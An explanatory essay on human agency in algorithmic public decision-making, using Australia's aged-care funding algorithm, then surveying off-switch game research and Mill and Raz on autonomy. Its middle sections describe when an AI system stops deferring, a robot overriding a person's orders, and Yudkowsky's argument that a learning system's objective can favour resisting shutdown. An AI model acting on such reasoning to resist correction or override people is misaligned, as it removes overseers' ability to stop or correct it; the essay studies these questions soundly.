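# Should AI planning systems leave room for human choice? Human agency in algorithmic governance

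## What AI planning systems decide and where people can still choose

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to make public decisions or help officials make them. Much of it is already routine. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a machine-learning system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that produces risk scores for child-welfare screening, and systems in Los Angeles and New York that adjust traffic signals. Other agencies use software to draw up school timetables, check benefit claims or recommend whom to detain. The main disagreement is about how much of this decision-making should be left to people.

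A decision-support system gives a score, a forecast or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. A planning system goes further and searches for the course of action that best meets a stated objective, such as the timetable with the fewest clashes. Deference means that a system leaves a decision to a person although it could act itself. It is meant to protect human agency, which is people's capacity to form aims and to affect what happens to them by their own choices. Autonomy is narrower and means governing one's own life by one's own reasons. Engineers also use the word for machines that run without supervision.

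### One home-care package, four arrangements

Australia's Support at Home program, for example, subsidises help such as cleaning and cooking for older people living in their own homes. An assessor talks to the applicant, for up to three hours if the needs are complex, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that includes clinical tests. The assessment delegate, an official with the legal power to approve care, must then assign the applicant a funding level. Software can be used in this last step in four ways.

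In the simplest arrangement, the software turns the answers into a score, such as one for mobility or memory, and shows it to the delegate. She reads it alongside the assessor's notes and picks a level, and nothing happens until she does. If the software also proposes a level, the delegate still formally decides, but she can approve the proposal with a click and must give a reason to change it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, then becomes a serious worry.

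Under a third arrangement, the level takes effect after a set period, such as two weeks, unless the delegate or the applicant objects. Silence counts as agreement, so the applicant depends on somebody noticing a mistake, understanding it and finding the time to complain. Lastly, the software can set the level and start the payments without anybody looking at the case first. The applicant may be able to appeal, but only after the decision has taken effect.

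The software's ability does not determine which of these a government uses. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that how far an AI agent runs without its user is a design decision, separate from what the agent can do. They sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their running example, the same agent with the same tools and request can wait for the user to plan the work, draft a plan for the user to edit, or do most of the work and consult the user on direction. Their scale needs amending for public decisions because they define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. In home care that is the assessor or the department, not the older person, so a system could consult its user at every step without ever consulting the older person.

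Assessors' power to override the Australian tool has changed over time. They could override it during an early trial, according to Senate inquiry testimony by Julia Atkinson, a health department official, reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Consultants who reviewed the data of a larger trial in 2023 still treated as open "the extent to which a human decision-maker retains final responsibility", according to papers released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). The government settled the matter during its 2024–25 budget process, and the new rule took effect on 1 November 2025. The department's guidance for that date allowed assessors to depart from the tool's result to recommend residential care or certain short-term pathways, such as end-of-life care, but not to move somebody from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

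In setting the funding level, the tool now works much like the fourth arrangement, except that a person is still involved. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Atkinson answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and that the delegate's decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the applicant accurately. Applicants can ask for an internal review afterwards. About 800 had done so by the time of the hearing, The Medical Republic reported, and 24 of the 181 completed reviews led to a different decision. That 13 per cent is not an error rate, since it covers only people who asked for a review, and most of their cases were still open.

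### What an objective leaves out

An objective is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximize or minimize. The Australian algorithm classifies one applicant at a time and does not search for a plan. A planning system for home care would take the whole waiting list, a budget *B*, the cost *c*(*l*) of each funding level *l*, and the estimated benefit *b*ᵢ(*l*) of giving that level to applicant *i*. It would then look for the assignment of a level *l*ᵢ to each applicant that maximizes the total benefit, Σ *b*ᵢ(*l*ᵢ), while keeping the total cost, Σ *c*(*l*ᵢ), at or below *B*.

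Before the search begins, people decide what counts as a benefit, how to estimate it and how much money is available. The search works within those decisions. Suppose the builders measure benefit in avoided hospital days, and the last affordable package would save one applicant four days and another three. The first applicant gets it. Even if the second applicant's daughter is about to give up her job to look after him, the result is the same unless the formula has a term for carers. Such calculations include welfare, in the sense of how well people's lives go, only through measured stand-ins such as cost, health or crime.

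Builders can write down the objective and rules, or they can have the system learn them from data. The Australian department describes its tool as a rules-based algorithm, not a machine-learning model, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, although it drew on some 22,000 trial assessments to build it. Learning from data saves builders from spelling everything out, but the system can only pick up what past records contain. The system's own actions can also shape those records. Santoro imagines a city platform that sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, which then appear to confirm the prediction.

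A planning system cannot account for information it never receives or values that nobody wrote down. Assessors in Australia can type free-text notes about an applicant, but the algorithm does not read them. If the funding level depends only on the coded answers, two applicants with identical answers get the same level regardless of what is in their notes. Atkinson defended the notes because the assessor uses them afterwards to write the applicant's support plan. The Medical Republic also quotes Pocock, who asked in reply how important the notes could be if they had no bearing on the level of care or its priority.

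It is often harder to tell who sets the objective than who signs the decision. Ministers and legislators formally set it, but the analysts who pick the questions and weights share in the choice. The people who design an instrument may have no say over how it is eventually used. Lynda Henderson, who helped design Australia's aged care tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

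### Four places where a choice can remain

People can choose when they set the system's objective, and they can choose among plans if the system returns several. A near-optimal plan scores within a small set margin of the best plan on that objective. If the best timetable for a school scores 1,000 and the margin is 1 per cent, every timetable that scores 990 or more qualifies, and the school could pick among these for reasons that the score omits. A person can later override the system by replacing its decision or recommendation in a particular case. People can also correct the system by changing, pausing or withdrawing it, which affects every later case. Some researchers want the system to value these opportunities for human choice for their own sake, and measure them by empowerment, which quantifies how much a person's actions can affect future states of the world.

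A government can allow human choice at one point in a system and block it at another. In Australian home care, staff cannot override the algorithm's decision on ongoing funding levels, but the applicant and the assessor can still work out which services to buy within the level. The system itself is also open to correction. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). An independent review is due in the first half of 2027, and a Senate committee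 has also urged Parliament to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

The government prefers a narrower role for human judgement, which it expects to introduce in January 2027. In a July interview on ABC Radio National, published by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), aged-care minister Sam Rae said the Secretary of the department will be able to decide for the small number of people whose needs the tool does not capture neatly. This would be a real power to override the tool, but it would belong to the head of a department, who knows quite different things about an applicant from the assessor who visited her at home.

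Santoro worries more about the opposite pattern, in which officials can overrule any of a system's outputs but cannot see the assumptions and weights that produced them. He calls it the "oversight fallacy" to treat such a review as accountability when designers have already fixed the important trade-offs. A caseworker who can override a bad formula may not be able to tell that it is bad, and overriding it for one applicant does not protect the next, who may have a different caseworker.

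### The Emirates' plan and Albania's minister

On 23 April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government would move within two years to agentic AI, software that carries out a series of actions towards a goal by itself. In the government's account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, speaks of "autonomous execution and decision-making" and of models that act "without human intervention", but also calls AI a partner "to support decisions". The first description fits the fourth arrangement, and the second fits an ordinary decision-support system. Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "AI is no longer a tool. It analyses, decides, executes". In May, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews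 progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* again included both descriptions, with models "making decisions independently" and AI that helps to "support decision making". It is also unclear what "half" measures, since the two announcements refer variously to sectors, services, operations and processes.

Under the plan, the Cabinet sets the direction, a taskforce drives the work, and employees receive training. Ministries will adopt the systems in phases, with continuous assessment of performance and impact, which leaves room for correction. The software will do part of this assessment and correction, since Sheikh Mohammed expects AI to "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". Neither announcement mentions an official who may override a decision or a way for a resident to contest one, though press announcements seldom go into procedure, so such a route may well exist. But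 the government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they implement the new standards, which gives them little reason to hold a system back.

Albania's case sounds more radical but probably amounts to less. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a digital avatar, as State Minister for Artificial Intelligence in charge of overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's security-studies institute. A week later, the avatar told parliament it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Diella's documented work is more modest, and the German broadcaster DW traces it to a digital assistant that guides citizens through services on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The procurement role is an announcement by the prime minister, and *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) also presents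 it as one. The Decoder's *Albania turns to AI in fight against corruption in public contracts* found it unclear how much human oversight there would be. The ministerial title is therefore not evidence that software awards Albanian contracts. If Diella ranks bids for officials, it is a decision-support system.

### The dispute

The case for letting systems decide starts with how unevenly officials used their discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the Australian department, told the Senate inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received vastly different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Around 20 to 25 per cent of packages were approved at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. On this view, giving one applicant more than they need leaves less for the next person in the queue, and the power to override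 mostly helps those who argue well or meet a sympathetic assessor, while the people who lose by it go unnoticed. A single rule treats everyone who gives the same answers the same way, and auditors who find a fault in it can fix it for everyone at once. Rae has also estimated that restoring assessors' discretion would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times, figures that *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, a critical piece in Pearls and Irritations, calls unsubstantiated.

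Those who want people kept in charge point to what happened when agencies let algorithms decide. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the Emirates' plan reckless. They cite the Dutch system that wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho that cut disabled people's home care by 20 to 50 per cent overnight. They argue that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, while a system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anybody notices, and that the people with the least time and money then have to prove it wrong. Critics are not reassured by having a person formally responsible if that person cannot change the result. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, as saying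 that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" in the fairness of the Australian system. Some objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate algorithm. An older woman may care about having a say in how she lives at home, and about putting her case to somebody who can act on it, even if her funding would be the same either way.

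## Why a system unsure of people's wishes should let them decide

Having a say may be worth something to the older woman whatever the outcome, but there is also a case for deference based only on results. A planning system works from an estimate of what is good for people, and that estimate may be wrong. The people concerned often know something that would correct it, so the system can better achieve its own objective by asking them and accepting their answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents this argument as a small mathematical model. Much of the later debate is about what happens to the conclusion when one of the model's assumptions is changed.

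### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot can stand for any software that acts on somebody's behalf, so take a planning system for home care and one applicant. The system has a single plan in view, which is to replace her two long visits a week with five short ones. Let U be what the change is worth to her, on a scale where her present arrangement scores 0. She knows U but cannot write it down for the system, which has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The system's objective is to make her payoff as large as possible. It moves first and has three options:

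- It can act, which means making the change without asking. The payoff is U.
- It can switch itself off, which leaves her visits as they are. The payoff is 0.
- It can defer, which means showing her the plan and waiting. If she allows the plan, the payoff is U. If she switches the system off, the payoff is 0.

Suppose she is rational in the narrow sense that she allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Deferring then yields U when the plan is good for her and 0 when it is bad, which is max(U, 0). Its expected value, the average weighted by probability, is E[max(U, 0)]. Without her answer, the system must choose without knowing U. It can act, for an expected value of E[U], or do nothing, for 0, so the best it can do alone is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worth less than that, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both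 E[U] and 0.

If the system would otherwise have acted, letting the person decide avoids the expected harm of the bad plans she stops. If it would otherwise have done nothing, letting her decide adds the expected benefit of the good plans she allows. Either gain is above zero if the system gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad, even if it is nearly sure which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value.

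Deferring to the person helps only if her answer depends on U, the plan's value to her. If she approved plans by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth half of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting without asking, worth E[U], and dropping the plan, worth 0. The coin would stop some bad plans, but it would be just as likely to stop good ones.

Switching the system off here only stops one plan from going ahead, so it is closer to an override than to a correction.

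### How often the person may be wrong

Real applicants misread letters, get tired and agree to things out of politeness. Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the applicant misjudges it with probability e. Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the system defers, she lets a good plan through with probability p(1 − e) and a bad one with probability (1 − p)e. Deferring is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e).

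| Probability p that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins while |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 − 10e | e is below 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | e is below 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | e is below 0.01 |

A system that acts at p = 0.95 gets it wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and 5 per cent is also the most error it will tolerate in her. With these payoffs, then, it defers only to someone who errs less often than it does. (Below p = 0.5 its best course alone is to do nothing, and the limit on e becomes p.)

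The rule allows for more human error when the plan could do much more harm than good. Say the short visits would still be worth +10 if they suit her but −100 if they do not, because a missed fall could put her in hospital. At p = 0.95, acting is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 14.5e, so deferring is better as long as her error rate e is below about a third.

People also make different mistakes about good plans and bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that allows for this and for any probability distribution over U. In the formula, G is the average gain from a good plan, L is the average loss from a bad one, r is the chance that the person refuses a good plan, and a is the chance that she approves a bad one. Deferring is worth p(1 − r)G − (1 − p)aL. It beats acting when the loss she prevents, (1 − p)(1 −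 a)L, exceeds the gain she blocks, prG.

An official whose automation bias leads him to approve every plan has r = 0 and a = 1. Both amounts are zero, so asking him is worth the same as not asking. An official who refuses every plan makes deferring worth 0, whatever the plan. The average error rate doesn't show this difference, so a department that wants to know whether its reviewers add anything would have to measure separately how often they approve bad plans and how often they refuse good ones.

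Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed a more particular pattern, in which people slip mostly on matters of little importance. The person approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), so she is nearly always right about large gains and losses and close to guessing when U is near 0. A larger β makes her more erratic. If the system's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

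Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′(U) measures how steeply her chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she goes against the system's best guess. The first term grows with the system's uncertainty and with her responsiveness. The second is the value that would be lost if her interventions came at random. Their example of a case where the second term is larger is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so putting an off switch within her reach would be irresponsible.

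In the paper's simulations, a system was most useful to its users when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Builders could make it more willing to wait for people's decisions by making it more uncertain than that, but it would then be less useful. The loss was steeper when the system had more actions to choose among, which is a problem for planning systems, since they may search through thousands of timetables. In the game, asking people also carries no burden, which is seldom true for an agency with a waiting list.

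### What each side knows

The applicant in the basic game knows everything relevant. In practice, the system may have information that the carer assigned to her short visits is about to leave, while she knows that she hates being rushed in the morning. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied cases like this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a system may do best by sometimes acting without asking, even if the person never makes a mistake given what she knows.

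In their computing example, a person wants some files deleted. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and her assistant knows whether the deletion code suits version 1.0 (old code) or 2.0 (new code). All four combinations are equally likely. Old code on version 1.0 yields +3 and new code on version 2.0 yields +5. Old code on version 2.0 fails harmlessly, for −1, but new code on version 1.0 crashes the machine, for −5. If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The average is lower when it always asks because she then refuses old code on version 1.0, where it works, since she can't tell it from the code that crashes.

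The assistant could also tell her which code it has. She would then agree in the two cases where the code works and refuse in the others, for an average of 2, and the assistant could leave every decision to her. So the case for deference is much stronger if the system can explain its plan fully. But Garber and colleagues prove that adding a limited channel of communication, or giving the person more information, can sometimes make the best policy less deferential, though it never lowers the expected payoff. For home care, this suggests showing an applicant what the system knows about rosters before asking for her approval, and not reading much into a refusal from someone who saw only the proposed hours.

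### When the system has learned enough

As p rises in the table, the system should defer to fewer people. At 0.6 it should defer to someone who is wrong a third of the time, and at 0.99 to almost nobody. Learning has the same effect, because each complaint or past record can make the system surer of what such applicants want.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little doubt about the reliability of a person's answers can be enough to make a system act without asking. He adapts an example from *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, who also helped to devise the game. An assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice or defer to her. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18. Alice's answers could mislead Rob some 30 per cent of the time before booking outright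 became the better choice. Neth then moves the range to between −10 and 90, which makes booking worth 40 and deferring 40.5. Booking outright is now better if more than about 1.2 per cent of Alice's answers are misleading. People could easily exceed that rate, because they mishear questions, say yes to be agreeable and deceive themselves about what they like.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, has made a more troubling version of the argument, set out in LessWrong's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose that builders leave a system unsure which of several objectives is right, and have it treat people's behaviour as evidence. It accepts being switched off because people seem to know the answer. But it would do better by its own standards to stay on, learn all it can about the objective from observation, and then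 act on what it has learned without them. From then on it gains nothing by deferring. If it can foresee that point, its objective already favours resisting a shutdown today.

If the system stops deferring to people once it has learned the right objective, they lose no welfare, though they may lose other things. But if it has learned a wrong objective, they can no longer stop it. The obvious repairs fail. If people's behaviour told the system nothing about the objective, it could never learn enough to stop deferring, but it would have no reason to defer in the first place. If some uncertainty remained that no evidence could settle, the system could average over the possibilities and act as though it had always had a fixed objective.

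Russell calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Neth quotes. His reply to Yudkowsky's objection appears in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He says a system should start from weak assumptions and converge gradually. As long as it could still learn something, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. It could become certain of a badly wrong objective only if its builders had given the true one a probability of zero at the start. Continuing to observe is also a plan, so the system should propose it to people too, unless observing is sure to be harmless. If the builders did rule out the true objective but kept one that differs by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the benefit.

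Yudkowsky replied that a system stops learning when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, which can happen while it is still far from certain. He also expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would end up far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two men disagree about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

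An example from home care can test Russell's reply. Suppose a system learned from a trial in cities that short visits suit 95 per cent of applicants, and a department then uses it in a rural district where they suit only half. Applicants misjudge whether short visits suit them 10 per cent of the time. Because this is above the 5 per cent limit, the system switches everyone to short visits without asking. On the earlier payoffs, the rural applicants gain nothing on average, whereas asking them would have gained them an average of 4.

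The system expects 14 per cent of applicants to refuse. If it asked, it would find that 50 per cent did, so a few dozen answers should expose the error. Russell is right that evidence can correct a system whose assumptions allow for the truth. But this system has stopped asking, even though it was never certain. It would have to keep asking for the benefit of later applicants, even when asking no longer looks worthwhile in the current case. A system that plans across many cases might do that on its own, but one that scores each case separately will not.

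Letting people answer would help less than it seems if the system still made the final decision. When one rural applicant refuses, the system calculates a 32 per cent chance that she is right, so it would go ahead, even though the chance in her district is 90 per cent. Neth makes the general point that a system can value hearing from people without deferring to them, because deferring also means giving up the option to ignore what they say. He concludes that builders who hoped to avoid specifying the right objective must instead specify the right starting probabilities, and he sees no reason to think that is easier.

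Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent is also less comforting than it sounds, because it measures the error by what people lose. A formula that leaves out only carers may look almost complete and still leave one family much worse off. Yudkowsky mostly asserts his prediction that every known rule ends in disaster, at least in this exchange. His claim about resisting shutdown applies only to a system that can model its own future and obstruct its operators, which a funding algorithm cannot do. For ordinary public software, the more pressing danger is that it will stop asking people what they want without anyone noticing.

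### An obedient robot and one that infers preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the learning continues over many rounds. In each round, a person orders a robot to take an action. One robot always obeys. Another uses the orders to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of the possible actions, then takes the action that scores best by those estimates, even if she ordered a different one.

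If the second robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of its evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better whenever she is less than perfectly rational, because her mistakes vary from one order to the next while her preferences stay the same. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, its advantage over the obedient robot grew as it learned, and it obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were already best for her. When the person was more erratic, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to reach, because her orders were poorer evidence of her preferences.

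The advantage can reverse if the model lacks a feature that the person cares about, because the robot then treats her reasons as errors. Suppose a home-care system has no term for family carers. When the man whose daughter is about to give up her job asks for more help, the model cannot account for his request, so the system treats it as poor judgement. In the simulations, a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Superfluous features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that simply followed orders. This gives public agencies a reason to include many considerations in a model, even some that may turn out not to matter.

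How the robot estimates the weights also matters. Milli and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. A robot that uses it is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that infers the weights, and it takes the same actions even if its builders misjudged how error-prone the person is. This helps because the outcome of the off-switch game depends heavily on e.

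It also gives the robot a way to check its own model. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree with a person's first order, since some set of weights will usually make that order the best choice. So the robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in the paper) and checks after each order whether a model fitted to that order alone would have chosen the same action. If the match is poor, features are probably missing, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one that inferred preferences without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

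The people in these simulations are also simulated, and they make random mistakes, as the model assumes. If an applicant always understated her needs out of pride, her wishes would be harder to infer. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people differ from their model, and recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

### When a person cannot rank the options

A person may also be unable to say which option she prefers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes the game so that she first sends the system comparisons, such as preferring one risotto recipe to another. The system uses these to estimate her utility and the uncertainty of that estimate, then acts, does nothing or defers to her. The main results still hold. An uncertain system should always defer to a perfectly rational person. When the person's rationality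 is limited, uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient.

Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each of whom supplied 30 somewhat unreliable comparisons. Three of the four estimation methods tracked uncertainty, and systems that used them sometimes deferred. The fourth produced only a single best guess, and a system that used it never deferred. The researchers identify this method with neural networks, but the system failed to defer because it had no measure of uncertainty, which builders can add to a neural network too. The finding matters for public software because a score of "level 3" with no margin of error is also a single best guess.

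They then consider a person who finds two options too close to tell apart. She returns both, and the system has to decide how to value that answer. Under a cautious rule, it defers to her only if the lower of the two values, minus a penalty for vagueness, is at least as high as what it could get by acting alone. Under a permissive rule, it defers if the higher value is at least that high. Whether she gets to decide when she hesitates can therefore depend on a rule she probably never sees.

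The last extension gives the person several values, such as safety and independence, with no common scale for weighing them. One plan then beats another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. If the person is rational and the system is unsure what they want, no alternative beats deferring to them. This result is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the best choice, because many other plans may also be unbeaten. Benavoli and colleagues expect a system to defer more when the person has several values, because several are harder to estimate than one, but they do not prove this.

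### When the person is a public

All these models involve a system and only one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second person to future work, and Astral Codex Ten says in an aside that its discussion ignores the question. But public decisions usually affect many people, who want different things.

Suppose a planning system proposes that a school should start an hour later. Sixty families would each gain 10 units of benefit and forty would each lose 20, so the total is 600 − 800 = −200. If every family judges its own interest correctly and votes for it, the change passes by sixty to forty, even though the total makes it a bad plan. But if the sixty families are poorer and gains to them should count double, the total becomes +400 and the same vote was right, so whether the public erred depends on how much weight each family's gains and losses should get.

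Russell's talk slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if people share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that cannot be changed to benefit one person without making another worse off maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights. According to the slides, Critch, Russell and Desai found that when people's beliefs differ, the weights shift towards those whose predictions come true. That may suit business partners who agree to bet on their forecasts. It is harder to defend for a school, where a family that wrongly expected the bus to run late would lose influence over its own child's timetable. The slides also mention Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that benefits so much more than anyone else from whatever it receives that maximizing the simple sum of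 utilities would mean giving it everything.

More data would not settle the weights, because watching the families can show what each of them wants but not how much one family's loss should count against another's gain. LessWrong's point about uncertainty that no evidence can resolve applies here. If the system gives each of the two weightings a probability of one half, the average total is +100, so the system moves the start of the school day without asking anybody. Uncertainty led to deference in the original game because somebody else had the answer, but here nobody knows which weighting is right.

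Disagreement also gives people a reason to misstate their wishes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person does best by being honest in their basic game, but the proof assumes that the system fully shares her aims. A system that adds up the stated wishes of a hundred families does not share any one family's aims, and a parent who knows this may report a loss of 50 when the real loss is 20. If the system allows for exaggeration, it will give answers less weight, and honest families will lose influence too.

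The argument from uncertainty is therefore strongest for choices that mostly affect one person, who knows things the system does not. The applicant is a good judge of whether short visits suit her. An official who decides for her judges well only as far as he knows her circumstances and wants what she wants, so his error rate may be quite different from hers. For the school's timetable, somebody has to choose the weights before anyone can say what counts as an error. If an elected council is responsible for choosing them, the reason to leave the choice to the council is its authority to decide, since the off-switch game only measures mistakes against weights already in place.

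## Whether choosing for oneself matters apart from the result

Suppose a planning system were always right about people's welfare, including whether short visits suit each home-care applicant and which school timetable benefits each family most. Suppose also that it never broke down or favoured anyone. If it decided everything, would people lose anything that matters?

If a plan is certain to be good, the argument from uncertainty gives no reason to consult anyone. On the earlier figures, the plan is worth 10 if the system acts on it. If the applicant decides, and misjudges the plan with probability *e*, its expected worth is 10 − 10*e*. Letting her decide cannot improve the result, so any reason to do so must be independent of the result.

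A narrow planner counts only results, such as health, comfort and money, as welfare. A broad planner also counts what deciding does for the person who decides, including the practice she gets and the feeling that her home is still hers. The broad planner would leave some decisions to people, because it would sometimes find that an applicant is better off making her own mildly bad choice. It is therefore a harder test for those who value choice, since it already leaves people every decision they benefit from making and keeps only the rest.

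### Mill on choosing a plan of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gives several reasons not to follow a custom merely because it is the custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, their conclusions may not suit someone else. And even when a custom is good and suits the person, someone who follows it only because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in judging or wanting what is best.

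If the planner's instructions replace custom, the worries about narrow experience and poor fit disappear, but the one about practice remains. Mill saw that this worry needed its own defence. He grants that a man might be "guided in some good path" without using his own judgement, and asks what he would then be worth as a human being. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and says it would be a considerable loss to exchange even imperfect people for them. But the planner replaces only people's decisions, so someone could agree with Mill about the machines and still be glad to have software draw up the roster.

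Mill compares judgement to a muscle, which improves only with use, and says people exercise it in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. On this view, a woman who lets the system set her visiting hours, and spends the time she saves running a choir, loses very little, but she would lose a great deal if it also picked her friends and the choir's songs. The argument therefore supports leaving people a large and varied share of decisions, but it does not show that any particular decision must be among them. It is also weaker for somebody with advancing dementia, whose judgement is unlikely to improve with practice.

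One sentence in the book seems to go further. Mill writes that a sensible person's way of arranging his life is best because "it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. That reason would count even against the broad planner. But Mill then says that a man cannot get boots that fit unless somebody makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. This argument is about fit, so it does not count against the broad planner, which tailors everything to the person.

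Mill mostly treats individuality as part of happiness. On that view, a planner that decided everything would be wrong about welfare and therefore imperfect. This is a good answer to the narrow planner, but it is fully compatible with the broad planner.

Mill's other arguments are weaker against a perfect planner. He wanted "experiments of living" so that people could learn from each other which ways of life are worth copying, but such experiments are unnecessary if the planner can already predict the results correctly. He also limited his principle to matters that do not primarily concern others. The principle probably covers how an applicant spends her home-care budget, but it does not cover the size of the budget, because other applicants depend on the same funds.

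### Raz on when to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another's. Under his service conception of authority, an authority must serve the people it directs. The main test is the normal justification thesis, which says that a person normally has authority over someone who would act better on the reasons she already has by treating that person's directives as binding than by working things out herself.

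A patient who takes six medicines has reason to avoid dangerous combinations, and she will avoid more of them by following a pharmacist's schedule than by making her own. Treating the schedule as binding means not reconsidering each dose. If she followed it only when she agreed with it, she would make the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

The perfect planner passes this test for everyone on every subject. People have reasons to choose congenial friends and to marry well, and they would act better on those reasons if they obeyed the planner. But Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, adds an independence condition, which requires that acting on the right reasons matter more than deciding for oneself. Drug doses meet this condition, but choosing one's friends surely does not. Choosing who helps an older woman in the shower is a harder case. She wants somebody competent, but she may also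 mind a great deal if somebody else decides who sees her undressed, however good the choice.

A defender of the planner can object that the independence condition assumes what is in dispute. The condition allows that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, but it doesn't explain why friendship is one of them. Mill's account of practice partly explains this. Another reason may be that a friendship someone else arranged is not quite the same as one the friends chose themselves, so in some matters the result can't be separated from who chose it.

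The condition also applies to one kind of matter at a time. An applicant might reasonably give up decisions about her doses, then her meals, then her bus routes and her bedtime, and end up with almost nothing to decide. Mill would object to this result because he cared about how much of her life a person directs, but a department that approved each new automated decision separately might not notice it.

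Even if the planner is always right, that does not obviously entitle it to give orders. An accountant can advise a client but has no right to fine him for ignoring advice that would make him richer. The planner could also just advise. If the applicant trusted a perfect adviser, she would get the same result as if it had decided for her, and she would still have made the decision. The case for giving the planner power therefore rests on people who would reject good advice.

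### A public's claim to govern itself

Personal autonomy concerns a person's own life, while a public's claim to govern itself concerns shared decisions. A society can have one without the other. Australia's Parliament could vote to keep the home-care algorithm's funding decisions final, and the public would then be governing itself, but applicants would have no more say than before. Conversely, an unelected administrator could let every applicant choose her own carers. One vote among millions gives a person hardly any control over her own circumstances, so its value to her must lie mostly in something else, such as equal standing with her neighbours.

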